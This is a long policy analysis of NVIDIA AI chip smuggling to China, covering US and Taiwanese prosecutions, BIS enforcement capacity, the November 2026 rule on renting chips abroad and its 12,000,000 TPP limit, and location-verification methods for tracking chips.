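| Super Micro (New York) | servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips | Company-1, Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw not guilty, Chang at large | company audits, Commerce inspection |
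| Earthmade (Los Angeles) | GPU servers | Malaysia and Singapore | over $300 million alleged | Lui arrested in October 2026 | export paperwork |
| Hao Global (Houston) | over 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered | Hao Global, as a US customer | about $160 million | Hsu pleaded guilty, Yuan and Gong not guilty | seller's compliance assurances, a BIS seizure |
| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | Janford Realtor | $3.89 million in wire transfers | charged in November 2025 | agents stopped a shipment |
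| ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | H100s and gaming cards | customers in Asia outside China | tens of millions of dollars alleged | charged in August 2025 | a US officer's check in Singapore |
| Flying Tiger Tech (Taiwan) | 130 B300 servers | Flying Tiger Tech, for use in Taiwan | probably at least $78 million (estimate) | nine people indicted in August 2026 | approved-buyer list, end-user agreement, site inspection |

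In the Earthmade case, the FBI and other agencies investigated Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), officers arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries, which Uko (2026) identifies as Malaysia and Singapore in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. About $176 million allegedly came in by wire transfer.

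The Tampa case is much smaller. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes how Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li allegedly exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, using a company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors say Janford never completed a property deal. The company paid nearly $2 million to an Alabama company whose owner calls it an AI infrastructure business, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*. The 400 A100s have a combined TPP of about 2 million, roughly the same as 126 H100s. A cluster of that size is far below every reporting threshold for AI developers, but the export controls have no minimum quantity.

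In the older Los Angeles case, the Department of Justice charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang over exports by their company, ALX Solutions, between October 2022 and July 2025. News reports at the time listed H100s and RTX 4090s among the hardware. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but its total processing performance (TPP) is about 5,300, so export controls cover it. Reuters reported that a US export control officer in Singapore tried to confirm one large order but could not establish that the chips had arrived.

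Taiwan's case began with an order for 130 servers containing B300s, a newer model than the B200. Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese server trader, declared it would install them in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of the servers went to China. At eight chips each, those 74 servers would hold 592 B300s.

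A sixth US case shows how openly some sellers looked for intermediaries. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three men, Zheng, Kelly and English, of conspiring to smuggle AI chips. Department of Justice court papers include a 2024 draft message in which Kelly sought partners who could "act as a pass through partner for customers in China". Fortune (2026) quotes Zheng's alleged instruction to the others: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." As of May, the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

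Dennis finds the same pattern in four of the US cases. A company with no obvious link to China buys the hardware, false paperwork hides the real buyer, and the goods pass through Southeast Asia. These companies ranged from Janford, which barely existed as a business, to Company-1, which could pay for $2.5 billion of servers and was supposed to have data centres to put them in. A buyer that appears to run a small GPU cloud has a believable reason for ordering hundreds of servers, so it is harder for the seller to tell an honest neocloud from a front.

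### Houston and the White House

The other guilty plea came in the Houston case, from Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas company called Hao Global. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million, according to The Wire China. That is about $22,900 per chip. Lenovo called the deal "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity and compliance assurances. Hao Global received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme, according to the Department of Justice. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

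The $160 million covers attempted exports to China as well as successful ones. In February 2025, BIS investigators seized a shipment of GPU boards in Atlanta because its shipping information was wrong, CyberScoop reported.

Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who headed a Virginia IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Both pleaded not guilty. Hours after the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell H200s to approved customers in China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, then ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material on the policy, after a defence lawyer argued that it might help prove a client's innocence.

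On 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, Hoyt withdrew that demand and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Prosecutors argue that the policy change is irrelevant because nobody had a licence for the 2025 shipments. Their legal argument is stronger, since a later policy of granting some licences does not excuse someone who never applied for one. But a jury might be less likely to see the shipments as a serious threat after the president had approved sales of the same chip.

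EconoTimes also mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence in one of the five US cases it reviewed, but it does not identify the case or the evidence. Such a ruling can weaken a prosecution without showing that the exports were lawful, so chips may have gone to China even if the case fails.

### New servers more than used ones

The hardware in the biggest cases was new. Company-1 ordered from the manufacturer, Hao Global from Lenovo, and Flying Tiger through an official distributor. Dennis totals the sums in four US cases at about $974 million, of which the Super Micro and Houston cases make up $670 million (69%). It is unclear from public accounts whether the servers in the Earthmade case were new.

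The Tampa case is the most likely exception. NVIDIA introduced the A100 in 2020 and was selling two newer generations by the time of this case. Even if the full $3.89 million went toward the 400 A100s, they cost about $9,700 each, less than half of what Hsu agreed to pay for newer chips. The A100s could have been used cards or unsold stock, and the price alone is not enough to tell which.

The intermediaries in these prosecutions mostly resold new machines soon after buying them, so the cases so far give little evidence that China gets most of its smuggled chips from old data centres or bankrupt miners. But the sample is biased, because investigators are more likely to discover the diversion of new hardware. A manufacturer keeps records of a $100 million order and has a compliance team that may ask questions, while a broker who buys thirty used servers at an auction may have no records or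 compliance team.

The mix could also change as chips age. Large buyers installed their first H100s in 2022 and 2023, and many will want to replace them in the next few years. Hao Global bought servers inside the United States and then exported them illegally. The same route would work with used servers, but without a seller like Lenovo to ask for assurances.

### Where the checks stood

Most of the checks came at the first sale and relied on what the buyer declared. Lenovo received compliance assurances from Hsu. Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold B300 servers only to approved buyers who signed a promise not to resell them to customers in China. These checks create evidence for a later prosecution and may deter an honest company from reselling carelessly, but they do little against a buyer willing to lie unless someone verifies the declarations.

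Under the Taiwanese system, an order of eight or more servers triggered an inspection at the buyer's site, so a buyer could have ordered seven servers, with 56 chips, without being inspected. Flying Tiger's order was far above that limit, but according to the report that Tom's Hardware cites, a distributor called Albatron Technology placed it on Flying Tiger's behalf, which kept Super Micro from looking into part of Flying Tiger's dealings itself. Each company in the chain could assume that another had checked the customer.

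Checks on goods in transit worked better in the few cases where officials made them. BIS stopped the boards in Atlanta, and agents stopped the 50 H200s in the Tampa case. A seizure keeps the chips out of China, which a prosecution years later usually does not. But officials can open only a small share of outgoing boxes, and paperwork that looks accurate gives them no reason to pick a particular one. EconoTimes reports that in one Los Angeles case, shipments declared for Malaysia or Singapore had paperwork that appeared valid, and neither destination required a licence at the time.

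Only a few checks covered where the servers were after delivery, and the two best documented came late. The $510 million of servers had allegedly left for China by mid-May 2025, about three months before Super Micro's count and about seven months before the Commerce inspection. An accurate count in August could not have brought those servers back, but it would have given Super Micro a strong reason to stop supplying Company-1.

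Super Micro's case also exposes a weakness in letting manufacturers police their own customers. Liaw ran business development and sat on the company's board. A compliance officer who held up Company-1's orders was holding up billions of dollars of Liaw's sales. An outside inspector does not have this conflict of interest, but the alleged deception in December was also meant to fool an outside inspector, and may have succeeded.

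In November 2026, Commerce announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. If Company-1 is in one of those countries, the change would have required a licensing officer to review its orders before any server shipped. It would not have affected Lenovo's domestic sale to Hao Global.

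### BIS's staff and money

BIS investigates export violations with a small budget. It received about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and Congress raised that to about $235 million for 2026. This money also pays for writing rules and processing licences, and it covers goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly diverted over a few weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice the agency's budget for that year.

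BIS has fewer than 600 employees, of whom fewer than 200 are criminal investigators. It posts export control officers abroad to inspect buyers' sites. In 2025, one officer covered Southeast Asia, through which most of the alleged shipments passed, and had to check many kinds of goods besides chips.

If checking a serial number takes two minutes, one officer could check 2,107 servers in about 70 hours, or nine working days. It takes much longer to choose which buyers to visit, get the host government's agreement, and establish that the machines on display are the ones the manufacturer sold. One officer can do this at only a few sites a year.

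The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations worked with BIS on the Houston case, according to the Department of Justice, and Defense Department investigators took part in the Earthmade case. These agencies have far more agents than BIS, but BIS has the licensing records and the technical knowledge to recognise a controlled chip.

More staff would not help if senior officials blocked their work. On 3 December 2026, the CBS News article *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported claims by unnamed insiders that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had held up smuggling investigations. One source said cases had "died inside Commerce", and investigators reportedly turned to the FBI instead. If the claims are accurate, the number of prosecutions understates how much smuggling BIS had found.

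### How much gets through

Prosecutions give only a rough idea of how much smuggling there is. Dennis's total of $974 million is based on allegations, includes some failed exports, and leaves out undiscovered schemes. It also covers only a few weeks of the Super Micro case, which may have involved much more.

Outside estimates are higher but very uncertain. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied on press reports of individual schemes and other indirect evidence. At Hsu's price of about $22,900 per chip, 140,000 chips would cost $3.2 billion, or about 3% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue that year.

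The Financial Times used a more direct method for a shorter period, examining sales contracts and company filings and speaking to people involved in the trade. In July 2025 it concluded that at least $1 billion of NVIDIA chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that April. The alleged Super Micro shipments fall within those months. If both figures are right, one group of defendants could account for about half of the $1 billion minimum.

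The two estimates are compatible, since $1 billion a quarter would be $4 billion a year, but they cover different years and kinds of chip, and both depend on schemes that reporters found. The low estimate of 10,000 chips for 2024 is hard to rule out, because prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme became more brazen over time, and the only period for which they give a figure is in 2025.

Even the low estimate of 10,000 H100s would be enough for three clusters if the buyers kept the chips together. Each cluster could do enough AI training in 90 days to reach the EU's reporting threshold.

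## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement comes from an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The effect on a small cloud provider depends mostly on location. In most countries, a provider with 300 H100s is well below the size limit. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the same provider now needs a licence for new chips whoever its customers are, unless it has its headquarters in the United States.

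### The law before the rule

BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was a service, not an export, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the new rule considerably narrows that position but does not reverse it.

BIS had already issued a narrower warning in May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It said a seller might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud would train AI models for Chinese companies for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover most rentals, which are for ordinary commercial work.

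Congress has considered a broader change. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). The bill would give BIS statutory authority over remote access, as it has over exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, even when the server is in the United States. The bill was not yet law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) listed it among legislation "on the way". If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

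### What needs a licence

The new control, § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered chips, or servers containing them, with "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre giving companies from Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Indirect access counts too, as when a Singapore reseller rents the servers and passes the access on to a customer in Shanghai.

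In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoids the facts. A server maker that has seen its customer's draft contract with a Chinese tenant therefore can't protect itself by asking no further questions. But a seller that had no warning signs has not broken the rule if the data centre finds a Chinese tenant a year later.

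In that case, the data centre's owner or operator needs the licence, because the change of use counts as a transfer. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. A cloud that bought its servers second-hand therefore has the same duty as one that bought them new. The rule also lacks the exception that other export controls often make for foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts.

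Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The deadline is tight because the agencies that review licence applications normally have up to 90 days to decide. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive.

BIS will consider each application individually, so the rule does not ban these rentals. The licensing policy that BIS (2026) published in January allows case-by-case approval of sales to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000, and the B200's TPP is 36,000. BIS would therefore normally refuse to let a Chinese company buy B200s for a building in Shanghai, but it might let the same company rent them in Australia.

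Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could cover a lot of hardware, because China's largest internet companies run AI laboratories as well as shopping or video services. Compliance will also be hard to check, because a customer can use the same GPUs to rank videos and then to train a language model, and the provider may see only that the chips are busy.

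### The limit in chips

The number of chips that fit under the limit is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of each chip. For H100s,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3,

so a data centre can provide 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence but not 759. The table uses NVIDIA's published dense speeds to make the same calculation for other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Number within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A40 | 2,395 | 5,010 |
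| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | about 2,270 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | about 222 |

At $600,000 for eight B200s, a full allowance would cost about $25 million. Renting 758 H100s for a year at Vast.ai's advertised price would cost about $11 million. A Chinese start-up with a modest budget could therefore get all the computing power it needed without reaching the limit. A leading Chinese laboratory would want much more, although in about four months 758 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

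The limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so it allows fewer chips of each new generation. A cloud with 300 H100s is at 40% of the limit. The same number of B200s would put it at 90%, and 300 B300s would put it at about 135%. The limit will gradually apply to smaller companies unless BIS raises it.

Among consumer cards, the rule covers the RTX 4090 but not the RTX 3090. Ten thousand RTX 3090s have a combined TPP of about 22.7 million, nearly twice the limit, but the rule requires no licence to supply them. HIVE's old mining fleet also had a combined TPP several times the limit, but if its cards were mostly A4000s, most of the fleet would have been exempt too.

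A mixed data centre is harder to assess. Suppose it rents 500 H100s and 2,000 RTX 3090s to a Chinese company. The H100s alone come to 7.9 million TPP, and the gaming cards bring the total to about 12.5 million. Since the licence requirement applies to covered chips, it would make sense to leave the gaming cards out of the total, but an operator that close to the limit would want BIS to confirm that.

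### INF Tech's chips in Indonesia

The best-known rental above the limit involves INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech had arranged to use about 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks of 72 chips each for about $100 million from Aivres, a US server company partly owned by Inspur. The arrangement was legal at the time because the chips went to an Indonesian company and stayed in Indonesia.

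Using the B200's TPP,

2,304 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million,

which is about seven times the limit. NVIDIA rates the version in these racks slightly higher, so the true figure may be closer to eight.

If Aivres made the same sale today, it would need a licence, both because it would know about the Chinese tenant and because Indonesia is one of the five countries where advanced chips now generally require one. Indosat would need a licence by February to keep serving INF Tech at this scale. It could instead cut the rental to four racks, which together have a TPP of 10 to 12 million.

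INF Tech could also try to rent four racks at each of eight separate data centres, which would keep it below the limit at every one. Moving the existing racks to other companies in Indonesia would require licences, but eight clouds in other countries might already have suitable chips. INF Tech could use them to run finished models, though training one large model across eight sites would be slower and more difficult.

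### Several customers or several clouds

A cloud provider with 300 H100s in a single building can rent all of them to any Chinese company, whether a university spin-off or Alibaba, without a licence under § 744.24. The provider might still come under the rule if it linked its data center with those of other providers, because the limit also applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three linked sites with 300 H100s each have a combined TPP of 14.2 million, which exceeds the limit.

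The rule is less clear about how to count computing power when several Chinese customers use the same building. Suppose a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated companies in Shanghai. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on access at the data centre, which suggests adding the customers' computing power together. The firm also lists how to aggregate it as a key subject for public comments, so operators have reason to be cautious.

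The limit does not apply to the total that one customer rents from unconnected providers. If five such providers each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, each supplies 11.1 million TPP and stays below the limit, but the company gets 3,500 H100s, or 55 million TPP. If those chips worked together efficiently, they could reach the EU's reporting threshold for training in under three months.

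The company might use its own software to connect those rentals, with methods for training a model on distant machines over the internet. A regulator could argue that this turns the five sites into linked data centres. The providers could reply that their facilities share nothing and that they could not have known about one another. Unless BIS collects rental records from all five, nobody is likely to raise the question. The gap in this case is mainly below the threshold, and it is also hard to detect in practice.

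### Licences in five countries

The second part of the rule matters more to small cloud providers in Southeast Asia and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so companies now need a licence to send covered chips to those countries or transfer them within those countries. The 12,000,000 TPP limit does not apply to this requirement, so a company in Kuala Lumpur that orders a single server with eight H100s generally needs a licence, even if all its customers are Malaysian.

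Even the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let the same company buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The new requirement lets officials ask who is paying, who will use the chips, and whether the building has enough power, which nobody publicly answered about Megaspeed. Officials will have to ask these questions about small orders as well as large ones.

Companies are exempt from the country requirement if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that exempt companies must file monthly reports. The exemption lets Microsoft bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud provider can. If Microsoft then rents more than the limit there to Chinese companies, § 744.24 still applies, because the exemption covers only the licences for the five countries.

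The exemption could attract front companies. Hao Global, the company in the Houston smuggling case, was based in Texas. A similar firm could claim to be buying servers for its own data centre in Johor. The reports would at least give BIS a record of the shipment to check.

### What a small cloud has to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country. This goes further than the identity checks Commerce proposed for US clouds in 2024, which let a provider disregard an owner who held less than 25% and had no substantial control. A cloud provider would now have to look for even a small Chinese shareholding, although the shareholding would not by itself require a licence.

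A foreign cloud near the limit therefore has to establish where each corporate customer is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is. A registered address is not enough, as Alibaba's Singapore shell company showed in the Megaspeed case. If a customer resells capacity, the cloud also has to know who uses it. It then has to add up the TPP available to these users and repeat the calculation when a customer expands, changes owner or starts reselling.

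The cost depends on how many customers need a serious check. A cloud provider with 50 corporate customers would spend about $2,000 to check them all at the $39 per customer that BIS estimated for its 2024 proposal, or $25,000 to $225,000 at the $500 to $4,500 that banks spend on customer reviews. If it rented out 300 H100s all year at $1.65 an hour, it would earn about $4.3 million, so the highest figure would be about 5% of its revenue. Most customers would cost much less than $4,500 to check, and a company well below the limit could check its few large accounts more thoroughly.

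A cloud provider with 300 H100s in one building that isn't linked to others can't exceed the limit, whoever its customers are, so the checks would rarely affect whether it needs a licence under § 744.24. It still has to avoid customers on US blacklists. Its suppliers may also demand the same information, since they have to decide whether a sale needs a licence and may not trust the provider's estimate of its size.

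### The first two weeks

Suppliers quickly went further than the law required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that companies selling NVIDIA chips had told neoclouds they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. NVIDIA's own policy had been to refuse customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms.

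The legal allowance of 758 H100s may therefore be of little use to a small cloud that needs new chips. A supplier has good reason to set its own limit at zero, since checking that every customer stays below 12,000,000 TPP would take work and selling a few servers would not justify the risk. Clouds that already own their chips or buy them second-hand have made no such promise, so Chinese customers may turn to them.

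Companies have also begun to sell hardware they bought for Chinese tenants. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have come onto the market since the rule took effect, and that their rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month. Some Asian data centres are looking for American customers instead. Lower prices could help small clouds elsewhere, although anyone reselling the chips within the five countries will generally need a licence.

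Nanos and colleagues relay reports that NVIDIA told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks paused related loans. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The total includes delays, so some of the business may return once BIS grants licences or the data centres find other tenants. It is too early to tell how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

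Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, expects both Chinese AI companies and the financiers of Southeast Asian data centres to lose out. Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market, and Garcia Herrero considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That is fair for new buildings designed for tens of megawatts, since 758 H100s need only about 1 megawatt, but not for the smallest clouds, which may have a few dozen servers in part of someone else's building.

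Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia has required permits for exports of US AI chips since July 2025, but those permits don't cover customers who log in from abroad. China has threatened countermeasures.

### Renting compared with smuggling

The main argument for the rule is that a model trained in Johor is as useful to a Chinese company as one trained in Shanghai, so unlimited rental abroad undermines chip sale restrictions meant to slow China's development of advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites possible uses in weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It calls the control "a logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

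The strongest practical objection to the rule is that rented chips give the United States more influence than smuggled ones, for the reasons Egan and Heim gave when they argued for identity checks. If the rule pushes Chinese companies from renting chips to smuggling them, officials could lose both that influence and the customer records.

How serious this is depends partly on how much smuggling already happens. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. At CoreWeave's 2024 ratio of power to GPUs, that would be about a million chips, far more than the 140,000 that the Center for a New American Security estimated for 2024 alone. SemiAnalysis bases its figure partly on private data, but it also cites public trade statistics, in which the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to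 China.

Smuggling need not explain most of that discrepancy, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent. The statistics also include ordinary servers that need no licence. Prices are better evidence of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain unless many of them are AI servers. If they are right about the scale of smuggling, it is already well established, and the rental rule addresses only part of China's supply.

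AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training models in China and running them abroad. A large training run needs its chips close together, but a company can serve users from many unconnected sites with 100 or 200 B200s each, staying below the new limit at every site. The rule could therefore make small clouds more important to Chinese AI companies.

### Legal authority and enforcement

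BIS has clear authority to control a new sale. It has long required licences for goods based on their intended use, and this rule adds another use to the list. Its authority is less certain when a data centre changes tenants after the sale. Export regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change of use, but a cloud company could argue that it has always used the chips for the same purpose, which is to rent them out. BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 would support that argument.

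Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Data centres that relied on the old opinions may object to any suggestion that they broke the law. But a lawsuit would be difficult, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the procedural requirements that govern other federal rules. Crypto miners relied on such requirements to stop the government's electricity survey in 2024.

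The way the government produced the rule may also cause problems. According to a press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau's staff will have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system, terms they may not have chosen.

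BIS can punish a foreign data centre by cutting off its supply of US technology. In late November, it added Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). Suppliers now need licences to sell to them, which BIS will normally refuse. Unlike § 744.24, the listing has no TPP threshold. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions and tighter export controls.

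These penalties work best against companies that need more American chips, such as a large cloud provider that plans to buy the next generation. A small firm with 800 used H100s and one Chinese customer may have no plans to expand, and it could operate for years before its hardware became worthless. To penalize the firm, BIS would have to learn that it existed and then show that the customer had access to more than 758 of the chips.

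The rule's largest gap is inside the United States. Chinese companies can still rent chips in American data centres, and Nanos and colleagues note that these companies can also build data centres there and use them from abroad. No export takes place in either case. With the 2024 identity checks, US providers would at least have known who these customers were, but the checks never took effect. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, BIS could require licences for such rentals, though it would still need to write another rule.

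## Tracking chips after they are sold

An export licence records where a chip is supposed to go, but officials may not know where it is a year later. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check that advanced AI chips sent abroad had not gone on to China. One method checks a chip's location over the internet, and NVIDIA has begun to require some customers to use similar software. These methods suit new servers much better than used ones, and the bill would not cover most former mining cards.

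### From treaty inspections to chip smuggling

Much of this work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed a way for countries to check that others were obeying limits on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and use records kept by developers to work out which training run produced each snapshot. This fails if a developer has chips that inspectors don't know about, so the system also needs a directory of who owns each chip.

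Later proposals kept the directory and the random sampling but usually left out the snapshots, because they were meant to catch smugglers. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security recommended a chip registry and random inspections. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank IAPS, found that methods based on signal delay were the most promising way to check chips remotely.

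Engineers have since built delay-based checks. A small team of data-centre security experts demonstrated one on NVIDIA's H100, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, and NVIDIA introduced its own tracking software in 2025. There is still no public sign of a working registry of chips and their owners.

### How a location check works

The check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops the chip from preparing a reply in advance.

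Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip is:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A chip with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so a chip that replied entirely over fibre would be within about 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit is safer to use because some links are faster than ordinary fibre.

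Suppose a server is meant to be in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a chip in Johor might take 30 milliseconds when the network is busy. A failed check is therefore a reason to try again or send an inspector, but it does not prove that anyone has moved the chip.

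Using several landmarks can narrow down a chip's location, because each one sets a maximum distance to the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the median accuracy of delay-based methods at about 60 miles (97 kilometres). The research centre CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light, 32 kilometres adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip, so a router delay of that length can shift the estimate by 32 kilometres.

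This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city. It also can't show who is using the chip. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia would have passed every location check, because they never left the country and the Shanghai company used them remotely.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* discusses two other approaches: satellite positioning, and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside a permitted area. Satellite positioning would require adding a receiver to the hardware, and the signals are weak inside buildings. Geofencing would let someone other than the owner restrict a chip, which is what many buyers fear most about tracking. A delay-based check needs no new hardware if the chip can already sign messages, and it doesn't affect the chip's performance.

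### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers see where their GPUs are, monitor their condition and verify their integrity cryptographically (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It combines communication delay with telemetry, the data a server reports about itself, to check whether a chip is in an authorised place (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

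NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software was optional at first. NVIDIA then made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. It did not give a start date, list the chips covered, or say what would happen to companies that refused.

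Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of what NVIDIA has sold, since CoreWeave alone had over 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. Voltgrid News also reports that, according to NVIDIA, only its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips support attestation, the signed reports the software relies on. But the independent team got a signed location check to work on H100s, which are from the generation before Blackwell, so the obstacle for that generation may be NVIDIA's software more than the chip.

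NVIDIA can require neoclouds to install the software because they want its next chips. A company that buys twenty used servers from a broker may have no contract with NVIDIA and no plans to order from it, so it has little reason to install the software. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it would have to know that a second owner exists to inspect that owner's site.

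### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers have loosened the *Chip Security Act* considerably since May 2025. The original version (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. An August 2025 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended that to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares with the original. The most recent full text is the amendment Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

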